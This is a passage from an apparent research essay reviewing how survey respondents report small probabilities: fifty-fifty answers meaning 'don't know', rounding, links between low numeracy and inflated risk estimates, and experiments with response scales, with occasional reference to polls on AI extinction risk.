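The HRS has asked many more people a similar follow-up question. The survey asks for the percent chance that shares in large US companies will be worth more in a year's time. Since 2006, interviewers have asked anyone who says 50% whether they think the shares are about equally likely to rise or fall, "or are you just unsure about the chances?" *Stock Market Crash and Expectations of American Households* (Hudomiet, Kézdi and Willis, 2011) uses the answers from 2008. Of the 11,885 people in its sample who gave a probability, 2,005 said 50% and then said they were unsure. Leaving these people out removed the peak at 50%.

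Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, counted 3,399 answers of fifty per cent in the full 2008 survey. Of the people who gave them, 2,124 (62%) were unsure. They could have declined to give a number, as 3,099 others did, nearly all by saying "don't know". So allowing people to skip a question doesn't get rid of fifty-fifty answers. Together, those who were unsure and those who said "don't know" made up about a third of everyone in the survey.

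The share of "fifty per cent" answers that mean "I don't know" is probably higher for a rare disaster. Many sensible people think stock prices are about as likely to rise as to fall, but very few healthy people think they are as likely to die this year as to survive it, so more of the fifties would have to come from people who are unsure. The share is harder to guess for extinction from AI, because some people who have thought about it at length give probabilities around 50%.

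The follow-up question also makes people choose between two answers that can both be true. Someone may think a rise and a fall equally likely because they know nothing about shares, and this needn't be a mistake. Hudomiet and colleagues point out that the more uncertain people are about returns, the closer their chance of a gain should be to 50%. If returns follow a bell curve with an average of 7% and a standard deviation of 15 points, roughly the US record since the war, the chance of a gain is 68%. If the standard deviation is 60 points instead, the chance is 55%. But knowing little about a rare disaster is no reason to move its probability to 50%, because it has no equivalent of an average return near zero with possible outcomes on either side.

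Problems remained in the data after the unsure people were left out. The HRS also asked the others for the chance that shares would rise or fall by at least a given amount, such as 20%. About 17% of the 9,348 people in the final sample contradicted themselves, for example by giving a higher chance to a rise of at least 20% than to any rise at all. Another 21.5% gave answers that left no chance of anything in between. Kézdi and Willis had earlier found that many people changed their answer when asked the same question again 20 minutes later. Hudomiet and colleagues mostly blame inattention, since people answer in seconds and gain nothing by being right.

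### Answers that contradict the person's own range

Gouret looked for answers that carry no information, without assuming that they would all be fifties. He used three waves of a US telephone survey from 1999 to 2001, which asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a fund that holds a wide range of shares. Respondents gave the lowest and highest amounts the investment could be worth after a year, then the chance that it would be worth more than each of four amounts.

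Someone who says the investment will end up between $600 and $1,100 should be almost certain that it will be worth more than $500. Gouret allows for people who use "lowest possible" loosely by leaving up to a 10% chance of a lower value, so the answer should be at least 90%. An answer of 50% is therefore at least 40 points too low, and he classifies answers that far off as uninformative.

This test only works when the amount in the question falls outside the person's own range, as it did in the first question for 878 of the 1,231 people with usable answers. Across the three waves, 236 people answered 50% to that question, and at least 150 of these answers (64%) were uninformative. The true share could be higher, because Gouret couldn't classify a 50% answer about an amount inside the range. The 64% is close to the 62% who told the HRS that they were unsure, although Gouret never asked people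 what they meant.

In Gouret's counts, 17% of people said 50% when the amount was outside the range they had just given, although the answer should have been near 0 or 100%. When the amount was inside the range, 24% said 50%. So people were only somewhat less likely to say 50% when it contradicted their earlier answers. If 17% would have said 50% whatever the amount, nearly nine in ten of all the 50% answers carried no information about the probability. But some people who said 50% for an amount outside their range may have misunderstood the question about the lowest value, in which case the error would be in their range rather than in the 50%.

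Another 90 people gave a number other than 50%, usually a multiple of ten, that clashed just as badly with their own range. Fifties therefore made up 150 of the 240 uninformative answers, or 62.5%. In his summary, Gouret says that at least 65% of the fifties carry no information and that fifties are at most 70% of the uninformative answers. That share was 74% in a smaller group of 979 people, whose answers were complete enough for him to estimate the return and risk each expected. By these figures, a pollster who threw out every 50% would still keep between a quarter and two-fifths of the uninformative answers.

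Those leftover answers can hide real patterns. In the 1999 wave, people whose answers were clearly informative expected higher returns when they saw more risk, as finance theory predicts, and perceived risk accounted for 82% of the variation in their expected returns. Among everyone Gouret could classify, it accounted for only 11%. That figure rose to 43% when the uninformative fifties were left out, and to over 60% when the other uninformative answers were left out too.

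### Telling "don't know" from rounding

Kleinjans and van Soest (2010) reached a very different conclusion in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*. They analysed answers to four questions that the HRS asked 14,584 people between 1994 and 2006. In their statistical model, a person declines to answer, gives a fifty-fifty answer, or reports a belief rounded to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50.

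The coarsest kind of rounding turns beliefs between 25% and 75% into 50%, lower ones into 0% and higher ones into 100%. If it causes the fifties, there should also be extra answers at 0% and 100%. The model counts a fifty as a fifty-fifty answer only if rounding can't explain it. The table shows the results for the latest wave that included each question, as percentages of respondents.

| Question | Answered 50% | Estimated fifty-fifty answers |
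|---|---|---|
| Health will limit work within 10 years | 31.8 | 22.1 |
| Will work full-time after age 62 | 14.7 | 4.5 |
| Will receive an inheritance within 10 years | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Will leave an inheritance of $10,000 or more | 6.7 | 0.05 |

On the health question, about 70% of the 50% answers were fifty-fifty answers, which is similar to Gouret's result and to the HRS follow-up. On the question about leaving an inheritance, almost none were. Some of this difference is expected, because people have a fair idea of what they own but can't know how healthy they will be over the next ten years.

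The health question was also the only one with enough fifty-fifty answers to show reliably who gives them. College graduates were about 8 percentage points less likely to answer fifty-fifty than otherwise similar people who had only finished high school. Scores on a word-recall test, which Kleinjans and van Soest used to measure cognitive ability, made no significant difference. On all four questions, people who tended not to answer also tended to answer fifty-fifty when they did, which fits the idea that both are ways of saying "I don't know".

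In the published version, *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* (2014), Kleinjans and van Soest applied the model to six questions. They added the HRS question about shares and one about living to 75, both set out in the online appendix. Fifty-fifty answers mattered for some questions, but allowing for them, and for rounding and refusals, had little effect on the estimated distribution of people's beliefs.

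Much of the disagreement between Gouret and Kleinjans and van Soest comes from their methods' assumptions. Kleinjans and van Soest assume that 50% is the only number that can mean "I don't know". They take an answer of 30% to mean, at worst, a belief between 25% and 35%. Gouret objects that they would count some answers like 30% as beliefs even when the person's own range implies near-certainty. His method makes weaker assumptions but has narrower uses. It requires asking people for a range first, and it left more than a quarter of the answers unclassified.

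The model also depends on a doubtful reading of the answers at 0 and 100%. It assumes that beliefs follow a bell curve cut off at the ends of the scale, and it attributes any extra answers at the ends to rounding. But many people may be sure that they will never inherit anything. If so, the model overestimates how many people round to the nearest 50, and therefore counts as rounding some fifties that really mean "I don't know". The same could happen with a poll on extinction, where some respondents rule the event out completely.

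The finding that fifty-fifty answers hardly change the estimated beliefs is therefore weak evidence about rare disasters. The HRS questions either drew few fifties or concerned events that many people consider fairly likely, so a fifty-fifty answer was often close to what they might otherwise have said. For a one-in-a-million event, it is almost 50 percentage points too high, and if a fifth of a sample answers this way, the mean can rise substantially, as the mixture arithmetic showed. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, proposed redistributing the excess fifties over other values, which requires an assumption about where they belong.

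### Why people round

Nearly everyone rounds, so a round number alone is a poor sign that someone doesn't know. In Hudomiet and colleagues' sample, 99% of the answers about shares were multiples of five and 81% were multiples of ten, even after they removed people who were unsure.

In *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, a discussion paper from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, Dovern and Glas (2025) asked people why they round probabilities. In the bank's household survey, participants divide 100% among possible ranges for inflation over the next year. In July 2024, 92% of the 2,972 households in the sample used only multiples of five. Participants who had used at least one multiple of five were then asked for their main reason, and 2,174 answered.

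| Main reason for rounding | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| The round values are my actual expectations | 41.1 |
| To simplify the answer | 24.1 |
| Uncertain about the answer | 14.2 |
| To save time | 6.6 |
| Another reason | 4.1 |
| Not familiar with the concept of probability | 3.7 |
| Would rather not have answered | 3.6 |
| Not familiar with the concept of inflation | 2.6 |

Only 14% blamed uncertainty. Adding the people who didn't understand inflation or probability, or who didn't want to answer, brings the total to 24%, still far below the 62% in the HRS. The two figures are compatible because they describe different answers. The HRS asked only people who had answered 50% to a yes-or-no question, much as people say "fifty-fifty" in conversation. Someone who puts 20% on one range of inflation and 30% on another isn't using that phrase. People may also be reluctant to admit they were unsure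 when the list includes more flattering reasons.

The most common reason raises a question about what counts as reporting error. If someone's belief is no more precise than "about 20%", 20% is an accurate report of it, because they had no exact number to round. Dovern and Glas mention an earlier study of people's chances of developing dementia in which 49% likewise said their stated probabilities were what they actually expected.

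Dovern and Glas also measured how widely each person had spread the 100% across the ranges. People who said they rounded because they were uncertain had spreads very close to average. Those unfamiliar with probability had the widest spreads, and those who said the round numbers were their actual expectations had the narrowest. So researchers can't infer a person's uncertainty from rounding alone. People with more education or higher incomes were more likely to say they had rounded to simplify, and less likely to say they didn't understand the concepts.

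### Finer answers near zero

People round less when stating small chances. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, examined every probability question in the main HRS questionnaire from 2002 to 2014 (22 to 38 per wave). They compared each person's answers in the tails of the scale (0 to 24% and 76% to 100%) with their answers in the centre. About half of the respondents rounded less in the tails, for example by using numbers like 2% or 98% there but only multiples of ten in the centre. About 5% did the reverse.

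This suggests that many people treat the difference between 1% and 5% as more important than the difference between 51% and 55%. In log odds, the first difference is about ten times as large as the second. More educated people and those with better cognitive scores gave finer answers across the whole scale. People's rounding habits were also fairly stable from one survey wave to the next. In the version published in 2022, Giustinelli and colleagues used the 2016 answers to validate a method that relies on this stability. The method replaces each answer with the range of beliefs that could have produced it, given how that person usually rounds.

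If someone rounds probabilities near 0% or 100% to the nearest 5 percentage points, an answer of 5% can mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5%, and an answer of 0% can mean anything below 2.5%. Two people who both answer 0% could therefore have in mind probabilities that differ by any number of orders of magnitude.

The wording of the HRS instructions may also raise people's answers about tiny chances. The instructions define 0 as "absolutely no chance", and since 1998 they have included the example that someone who thinks rain is very unlikely tomorrow might say 10%.

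## Studies linking low numeracy to higher risk estimates

People can overstate a rare risk without answering 50%. Breast cancer is a useful test case because researchers can calculate a woman's risk and compare it with her own estimate. For a study published in 1995, researchers mailed a questionnaire to 200 women between 40 and 50 who had never had breast cancer, all patients of Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire. The 145 who replied typically overestimated their chance of dying of the disease within ten years by a factor of 22, and a quarter of them by a factor of 74 or more. The true chance was about 0.4%, so a typical answer would have been around 9%.

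The women overestimated the benefit of screening even more. The researchers assumed that screening prevents a tenth of deaths from breast cancer, and the typical woman's estimate was six times as high. This error multiplied their overestimate of the danger. The median estimate was that screening would save 6 women in every 100 over ten years, while the calculated benefit was 0.04 in 100. Fewer than one in 100 would die of the disease in that time without screening. Pessimism alone wouldn't explain why the women overstated a small benefit as well as a small danger.

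Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues, in *The Role of Numeracy in Understanding the Benefit of Screening Mammography*, tested whether more numerate women handle such figures better. They mailed questionnaires to a random sample of 500 women from a registry of female veterans in New England and analysed 287 replies. Each woman read that mammography reduces deaths from breast cancer either by a third or by 4 in 1,000. She then estimated how many of 1,000 women exactly like her would die of breast cancer in the next ten years, with and without yearly screening. Her numeracy score was how many of the three Schwartz items she answered correctly.

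Only 5.8% of the women who scored zero applied the reduction correctly. The share rose to 8.9% for a score of one, 23.7% for two and 40% for three. A woman who put her risk at 100 in 1,000 without screening and 96 in 1,000 with it counted as accurate, even if 100 was far too high. The result therefore shows that more numerate women were better at using a figure they had just read, but not that less numerate women overestimated their own risk by more.

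Some of the wrong answers suggest that low numeracy can also make estimates too low. A third of the women expected fewer than 300 heads in 1,000 coin flips, and 50 was one of the most common wrong answers. A woman who said 50 may have thought of "50%" and not converted it to a number out of 1,000. If she made the same mistake with a 5% risk, she would write 5 out of 1,000, a tenth of the correct figure.

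Still, most of the evidence points towards overestimation. In their review, Trevena and colleagues concluded that less numerate people tend to overestimate probabilities. *Factors Influencing Cancer Risk Perception in High Risk Populations*, a systematic review, describes a 2008 experiment by Zikmund-Fisher with 631 women who had a raised risk of breast cancer. The more numerate women thought side effects of tamoxifen, a drug that lowers that risk, were less likely.

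Results for education are less consistent. In *Accuracy of self-perceived risk perception of breast cancer development in Iranian women*, more educated women overestimated their risk by more than less educated women did. *Breast cancer risk perceptions of Turkish women attending primary care* also reports overestimates among the more educated, although most women in that sample judged their risk accurately. Education is only a rough stand-in for numeracy, and educated women may hear more about breast cancer. But these results count against assuming that a less educated sample will always give higher risk estimates.

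### Reactions to the same stated risk

Two people who give different estimates of their own risk may have different information or face different dangers. Researchers can rule out both explanations by giving everyone the same number and asking how large it seems.

*Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of British surveys from the summer of 2020. In one experiment, participants rated five chances of dying from Covid-19 after catching it, ranging from 0.1% to 20%, on an unnumbered slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk". Among the roughly 185 people who saw the chances without any other information, the less numerate gave higher ratings, and the gap was widest for the smallest risks.

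In a later experiment, Freeman and colleagues showed about 2,200 people a mock-up of a personal risk calculator's result, which gave someone's chance of dying from Covid-19 if infected. Each person saw one of four levels of risk, from 0.01% to 20%. Numeracy was measured on an eight-point score that included the harder Berlin test. Participants with lower numeracy tended to see the risk as larger (a correlation of −0.32) and to say they would be more worried if the result were their own (−0.21).

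The ratings are hard to translate into probabilities. Freeman and colleagues worried that people who saw a percentage might just move the slider that percentage of the way along. A numerate person who did this with 0.1% would leave the slider almost at the left end and appear to perceive very little risk. To check, the researchers gave another group an 11-point scale, and its average ratings differed significantly from the slider ratings only for the 20% risk. This makes the problem less likely to be serious, but the comparison didn't separate more numerate from less numerate people.

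Colomé, Rodríguez-Ferreiro and Tubau (2018), in *Too Worried to Judge*, found a similar pattern among 143 psychology students in Barcelona. The students read that 4 in 100 women over 50 have breast cancer and that 20 in 100 women over 40 have hypertension. They then rated, from 1 to 8, how likely a friend or relative of that age was to have each condition. For breast cancer, the less numerate students gave an average rating of 3.13 and the more numerate students 2.18. For hypertension, the averages were closer, at 3.64 and 3.36.

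When the risk was five times as high, the more numerate students raised their rating by 1.18 points and the less numerate by only 0.51. A slide presentation from Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, reports that less numerate people were also relatively insensitive to the level of terrorism risk in the figures they saw. The models of noise and shrinkage would predict this if less numerate people made more errors or relied more on a default.

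### Leisure activities with a known risk of death

*Estimating everyday risk* (Keage and Loetscher, 2018) came closer to a survey about rare disasters, because participants weren't told the risks. Keage and Loetscher asked 284 online workers to rate 20 activities by marking each one on a line from "very low risk of death" to "very high risk of death". The actual chances of death ranged from one in a million for walking 27 miles to 12,000 in a million for climbing Mount Everest. In a separate task, participants marked the positions of 11 numbers on a line from 0 to 1,000. Earlier research had found that more numerate people do better on this kind of task.

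People ranked the activities roughly in the right order but greatly understated the differences. On average they judged Everest about nine times as risky as the walk, when it is 12,000 times as risky. A proportionate answer was impossible because the line was only 800 pixels long. Even with Everest at the far right, the walk would have had to be less than a tenth of a pixel from the left end.

Participants who placed numbers too far to the right also tended to judge activities as riskier, especially the safest ones. The effect was very small. In the fitted model, someone with an average number-line error one standard deviation above the mean placed a one-in-a-million activity about 23% further along the risk line, and climbing Everest roughly 5% further. Whether people had done the activity themselves had a much larger effect. Age, gender, optimism and willingness to take risks made no significant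 difference.

Keage and Loetscher acknowledge that even the small effect may not reflect how people handle numbers, because both tasks involved clicking on a horizontal line and some people may tend to click further to the right. The study is therefore weak evidence for a link with numeracy, but it is fairly good evidence that almost everyone has trouble expressing differences of several orders of magnitude.

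### How large the link is

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.2 accounts for 4% of the variance in people's answers. The table expresses the main results this way. The figures for Colomé and colleagues are approximate conversions from the averages and standard deviations of their two groups.

| Study | What people judged | Result | Share of variance |
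|---|---|---|---|
| Freeman and colleagues | Size of a stated Covid-19 risk | *r* = −0.32 | 10% |
| Freeman and colleagues | Worry about that risk | *r* = −0.21 | 4% |
| Colomé and colleagues | Breast cancer, 4 in 100 | 3.13 against 2.18 | About 10% |
| Colomé and colleagues | Hypertension, 20 in 100 | 3.64 against 3.36 | About 1% |
| Keage and Loetscher | Risk of death in 20 activities | *f*² = 0.0005 | 0.05% |

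The last row isn't fully comparable with the others. *f*² is the variance an effect explains divided by the variance left unexplained. Here the total variance includes differences between one person's answers about walking, skydiving and Everest, which that person's numeracy can't explain. Short numeracy tests are also imprecise, which weakens all of these correlations.

A correlation that explains little of the variance can still produce a noticeable gap between groups. Suppose people's estimates of a rare event have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. With a correlation of −0.2, someone one standard deviation below average in numeracy would give an estimate about 2.5 times as high, on average, as someone one standard deviation above. With −0.32, the ratio would be 4.4. Either gap would matter in a poll, but both are much smaller than the typical 22-fold error about breast cancer.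 If these correlations are roughly right, numerate people must overstate rare risks too, and surveying only people who pass a numeracy test wouldn't remove most of the error.

### Why less numerate people might give higher answers

Less numerate people may have a weaker grasp of how small a small number is. This would explain why the gap between them and others shrank as the risk grew, both for Covid-19 and for leisure activities. But the noise model predicts much the same pattern if less numerate people make more random mistakes. Large risks would be a better test of whether less numerate people compress the whole range. If they do, they should give lower ratings than others to something with a 95% chance, but the largest risk in any of these three studies was about one in three.

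Less numerate people may also give higher estimates because they don't know the answer. In a Dutch survey, Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that less numerate people were more likely to answer "50%", apparently because they more often had no estimate. This can't be the main explanation in studies where the researchers have just told everyone the probability. Even then, someone who reads "0.1%" might have no idea what it amounts to and leave the slider near the middle.

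The spread of the ratings in Barcelona fits this idea. For breast cancer, the standard deviation was 1.74 among the less numerate students and 1.01 among the more numerate. Some of the less numerate students may have given very high ratings while the rest answered much like the more numerate students. Researchers studying breast cancer patients also found more variable answers among women with low health literacy, a broader skill that includes reading. The published averages can't show whether a minority of guessers causes most of the gap.

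In *Numeracy and the Perception and Communication of Risk*, the psychologist Ellen Peters argues that less numerate people get less meaning from numbers and so rely more on their emotions, their mood and whether they trust experts or the government. In one of her studies, people could win a prize by drawing a coloured jellybean from their choice of two bowls, one with 9 coloured beans out of 100 and the other with 1 out of 10. The second bowl offers better odds, but 33% of the less numerate participants and 5% of the more numerate chose the first, apparently because having nine chances to win felt better than having one.

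Relying on feeling doesn't always raise an estimate. Peters and colleagues told participants either that 10% of patients similar to a "Mr. Jones" would commit an act of violence or that 10 out of every 100 would. Highly numerate people saw about the same danger either way, while less numerate people saw less danger when given the percentage. Paul Slovic had found that percentages bring to mind a fairly harmless patient, whereas counts make people imagine someone attacking others. Freeman and colleagues also found that counts seemed riskier than percentages, but in their data the difference didn't depend on numeracy.

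Highly numerate people can be misled by feelings too. In another experiment that Peters describes, some participants rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. Others rated the same bet with a possible loss of five cents added, which makes it worse. More numerate participants gave the worse bet higher ratings, apparently because the tiny loss made $9 look large. Less numerate participants rated the two bets about equally.

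Colomé and colleagues suggest that feeling explains their result, since breast cancer is the more frightening disease. But it was also the rarer one in their scenarios, so rarity could also explain the result. The students also rated the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, which was 3 in 15, or 20%, according to the figures they had read. A positive mammogram should make the disease more frightening, yet the gap between less and more numerate students fell from 0.95 points to 0.35 and was no longer statistically significant. This favours rarity over fear, though many students probably couldn't work out the 20%.

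The worry ratings in the same study are also hard to explain if fear was the main cause. Less numerate students considered breast cancer no more severe than other students did. They were more worried about it than the others when they saw the figures as rows of small human icons, but not when they read them as text. The gap in judged probability didn't depend significantly on the format. Judged probability also correlated more strongly with how hard students found the information (0.35) than with how worrying they found it (0.27).

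Freeman and colleagues' data support the same conclusion. Judged risk and worry correlated at 0.81. Combining that figure with each measure's correlation with numeracy shows that, among equally worried people, the less numerate gave higher risk ratings (a partial correlation of about −0.26). Among people who gave the same risk rating, the less numerate were no more worried, and if anything slightly less. This suggests that they were worried because the risk looked large to them, rather than the reverse. The calculation is rough because it pools people who saw very different risks and relies on a single question about worry.

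Feelings may still play a role when nobody supplies a probability. In interviews conducted alongside the Covid-19 surveys, people rarely described their risk in numbers unless prompted. Half of them talked about what kind of person was at risk, such as someone old or unhealthy. Such impressions can also outweigh a stated number. In one condition, participants judged a 0.1% chance of death for an 85-year-old man with a heart condition and diabetes to be higher than a 20% chance for a healthy 30-year-old man. If less numerate people depend more on such impressions, their answers about AI may reflect how they feel about the technology, or about the people warning of it, more than how likely they think a catastrophe is.

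### Whether numeracy is the cause

Peters reports lower scores on an 11-item numeracy test among older people, less educated people and women. Any of these groups might give higher risk estimates for reasons other than numeracy. For example, before seeing any figures, women in Freeman and colleagues' last survey rated the overall threat from Covid-19 higher than men did.

A single background factor could explain the whole correlation between numeracy and judged risk only if it were strongly related to both. If numeracy has no effect of its own, its correlation with judged risk should equal the product of the factor's correlations with each. A factor that had a correlation of 0.5 with numeracy would need one of −0.64 with judged risk to produce the correlation of −0.32. The difference between men and women in the Covid-19 survey corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.15, so sex can't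 explain much. Several factors together could explain more, and general ability is the strongest candidate because it probably affects performance on any numeracy test.

Researchers have controlled for some of these factors, but mostly when studying other outcomes. Schwartz and colleagues adjusted for age, income and education when analysing how well women applied a stated reduction. Peters and her colleagues controlled for self-reported scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, and still found that less numerate people were more influenced by whether an exam result appeared as "74% correct" or "26% incorrect". *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* cites that work as evidence that numeracy matters beyond education and general intelligence. The finding about framing doesn't establish that numeracy has a similar independent effect on the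 size of people's estimates of rare risks, though it is reasonable to expect one.

When Freeman and colleagues analysed worry, they did control for age, sex, the size of the stated risk, how they displayed it and how dangerous the person already thought Covid-19 was, but not for education or general ability. Each extra point on the eight-point numeracy score went with about 3.5 points less worry on a scale of 0 to 100. Anxiety about mathematics may also contribute. Rolison, Morsanyi and Peters (2020), in *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension*, note that people who are anxious about maths or doubt their own skill with numbers also tend to understand risks less well. Such anxiety could lead someone both to do badly on a numeracy test and to give a careless estimate.

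Some less numerate people may give higher estimates because they really are at higher risk. Less numerate patients are about 40% more likely to have serious conditions such as diabetes or a past heart attack, even after researchers adjust for age, education, income and body mass index. This difference could explain part of a small correlation between numeracy and people's estimates of their own risk. It couldn't explain an error by a factor of 22, and it doesn't apply when everyone judges the same stated risk, or to human extinction, which would kill people regardless of numeracy.

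The most direct test would be to teach a random half of a sample how to handle small numbers, without telling them anything about the risk in question, and then ask everyone for an estimate. Enke and Graeber instead made the task harder by replacing plain percentages with awkward arithmetic, which moved people's answers towards the middle. This supports the idea that difficulty with numbers affects estimates, although the experiment didn't change anyone's skill.

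Telling people their risk improves their estimates, at least for a while. *Why Breast Cancer Risk by the Numbers Is Not Enough* describes a study in New York in which 34 women used RealRisks, an online decision aid about breast cancer. Their average estimate of their five-year risk fell from 10.4% to 5.3%. The share with accurate perceptions rose from 52% to 70% in the whole group and from 46% to 70% among the less numerate women. The study had no comparison group, and the women with the most extreme answers would probably have moved towards the average anyway. The women in the study had also received information about their risk, so they could give better answers without becoming more numerate.

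## Experiments on response scales for rare events

Pollsters can't make respondents more numerate, but they can choose the response scale. In several experiments, researchers asked everyone about the same events but varied the scale. If people get their scale at random, the groups should hold much the same beliefs, so a large gap between their answers must come from the scale. The most useful experiments ask about events whose frequency is known, because the gap alone doesn't show which answers are closer to the truth.

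### Four ways of asking how deadly a disease is

Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked 158 people how deadly 20 maladies are, from dental problems to cancer. American public health statistics supplied the actual death rates. Each person answered in one of four formats. For influenza, the questions were roughly these:

- Deaths per 100,000: of every 100,000 people who have influenza, how many die of it?
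- Number of deaths: 80 million people had influenza last year. How many of them died of it?
- Survivors per death: for each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
- Number of survivors: influenza kills 5,000 people in a normal year. How many have it and survive?

Any of these answers can be converted into deaths per 100,000 people affected, so the four groups should have produced similar figures. The table gives the converted averages for five of the maladies, using geometric means to limit the influence of a few enormous answers.

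| Malady | Deaths per 100,000 | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |
| Heart attacks | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |
| Car accidents | 6,195 | 3,272 | 31 | 6,813 | 2,500 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |

For car accidents and heart attacks, the question format with the highest average estimate gave a figure more than 200 times that of the lowest. A researcher who asked only for survivors per death would have concluded that people badly underestimate how deadly heart attacks are, while one who asked only for the number of survivors would have concluded that people badly overestimate it.

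Yet all four groups ranked the maladies in much the same order, with rank correlations between the groups' averages of 0.72 to 0.83. Each group's ranking also correlated with the actual ranking at 0.82 or more, so people knew a fair amount about which maladies are deadlier. The response format mostly affected the size of their numbers. A survey about extinction could likewise show fairly well which dangers people consider worse, even if its percentages mean little.

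Reluctance to write very large numbers probably explains some of the errors. The group that was asked for the number of influenza survivors typically gave a little under a million, when the right answer was about 80 million. In that format, a number that is too small makes the disease look deadlier than it is.

Asking for survivors per death is nearly the same as asking for "one in X", since 99 survivors for each death means a chance of one in 100. People's answers in this format were usually too large. They typically gave more than 600 survivors for each cancer death, when the true figure was below two. Some may have overlooked "for each person who dies" and given a number closer to a total. The format also confused people. Five of the 40 in this group answered in percentages, compared with one in the deaths-per-100,000 group, and those who answered properly agreed much less about the order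 of the maladies than people in the other groups.

The average answers in the survivors-per-death format ranged only from 2 to 188 deaths per 100,000, while the actual rates ranged from 1 to 37,500. For four of the five least deadly maladies, this format was more accurate than asking for deaths per 100,000, but for the five deadliest, its answers were too low by factors of about 20 to more than 200. An experimenter who tested it only on rare causes of death might have thought it was the better scale.

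A fairer test is how much the answers rise when the actual rate rises. In a line fitted to the logarithms of the averages, a tenfold increase in the actual rate raised the answers about fourfold when people gave deaths per 100,000, but only about 2.4-fold when they gave survivors per death. The other two formats aren't comparable, because those questions supplied a different true figure for each malady. In the shrinkage model, the survivors-per-death question gave people a much lower default and made them rely on it more. Their answers were more accurate as a result when the actual rate happened to be near that default.

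People were also less accurate than the averages suggest. Individual answers were typically off by a factor of about 10 in three of the formats and 33 when people gave survivors per death. In a second experiment, participants learned the correct answers and unexpectedly had to recall them an hour later. The group that had made the worst estimates remembered the correct answers best, so people may be able to learn to use a format they handle badly at first.

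### A line with an enlarged end

People who mark a chance on a line don't have to come up with a number, but Keage and Loetscher's study of risky activities showed that an ordinary line has too little space for small chances. The magnifier scale, introduced in 2000, adds a picture of a magnifying glass that enlarges the section from 0 to 1%. The enlarged section is logarithmic, so the step from 1% to 0.1% takes up as much space as the step from 0.1% to 0.01%.

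The magnifier scale's designers tested it on 100 veterans and family members and 107 university staff and students. Everyone estimated the chances of six events on the magnifier scale, on two ordinary lines (one labelled with words and one with numbers) and in the one-in-X format. The participants repeated the task about two weeks later. The magnifier did about as well as the ordinary lines. On the magnifier, 2% of answers were missing or incorrect, and 65% of people found it easy to use. The one-in-X format did worse than the other scales on every measure.

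The magnifier greatly lowered estimates for very rare events. The median estimate of the chance of having sextuplets was about 1% on the ordinary line and about one in 100,000 on the magnifier, a thousandfold drop. Estimates for likely events, such as catching a cold in the next year, didn't change.

The 1% may have been the smallest mark people could comfortably make, in which case the magnifier removed a reporting error. The designers' validity test can't confirm this, because it checked only whether the order of a person's answers matched that person's direct ranking of the six events (the correlation was 0.72). Dividing every small answer by a thousand would leave that order unchanged. Someone who only wanted to say "tiny" could also have marked the middle of the enlarged section without having a particular number in mind.

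Later experiments suggest that the magnifier can lower estimates of likely events too. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) reports three studies that randomly assigned people to one of the two scales. Two studies included 568 undergraduates in total, and the third included 222 patients with high blood pressure, who judged their own chances of a heart attack and a stroke. In all three, people using the magnifier gave lower ratings for the more likely events.

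The two sets of results may differ because of how the researchers compared the scales. In the original test, each person used every scale, and someone who had just given a figure for catching a cold could easily repeat it. Gurmankin and colleagues gave different people different scales, so no one had an earlier answer to match. Their design is closer to a real survey, where each respondent sees one scale. A magnifying glass over the smallest chances may suggest that the researcher expects a small answer, whatever the event.

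In their first study, Gurmankin and colleagues also gave half the students numerical information about the risks. The scale made no difference to those students' answers, but among the rest the magnifier lowered the answers for both likely and unlikely events. So a scale seems to influence people most when they don't already have a number to report. There is no established figure for extinction from AI, so answers about it are especially likely to depend on the scale.

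### Typed numbers and marked lines

Bruine de Bruin and Carman's 2018 experiment is the fullest comparison in the general population. They asked a nationally representative online sample in the Netherlands about the chances of death, flu and other health events. They randomly assigned people to answer in the open-ended format, on an ordinary line from 0 to 100%, or on the same line with a magnifier that appeared when people clicked on it.

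People gave fewer answers of 0, 50 and 100% on a line, with or without the magnifier, than in the open-ended format. The differences were largest among less numerate people. This fits Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin's finding that the peak at 50 depends on the response format.

For a rare event, having fewer answers of 50% lowers the average much more than having fewer answers of 0% raises it. If a tenth of a sample marks 10% on a line instead of typing 50, the average falls by four percentage points. If another tenth marks 1% instead of typing 0, the average rises by only a tenth of a point. Fewer zeros may not reflect more careful thought, because typing exactly 0 is easier than clicking on the exact end of a line.

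In all three formats, people's answers correlated with their health behaviour and with what later happened to them. Where the formats differed, the correlations seemed slightly stronger for the lines. This is some evidence that the lines got rid of meaningless answers without adding too many new ones. But the correlations would be the same if every answer were ten times too high, so they are little help in judging whether the probabilities people gave on the lines were about the right size. Both more and less numerate people liked the survey best when it used the ordinary line.

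Haase, Renkewitz and Betsch (2013), in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, compared known probabilities with the answers people gave on two rating scales, a line, and two numerical formats. Participants learned the probabilities either from cases shown one after another or from pictographs, which show all the cases at once. Answers in the numerical formats generally correlated best with the true probabilities and came closest to them. The severity of the events made no difference.

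The two experiments seem to disagree about whether numerical formats work better than lines, but their participants differed in what they knew. Those in Haase and colleagues' study had just seen evidence from which they could form an estimate, and a numerical format let them report it precisely. Many of the Dutch respondents had no estimate of their chance of dying, and an empty box made them more likely to type "50". Haase and colleagues also found that pictographs improved the answers in every format, so part of the difference between scales came from how well people had taken in the evidence.

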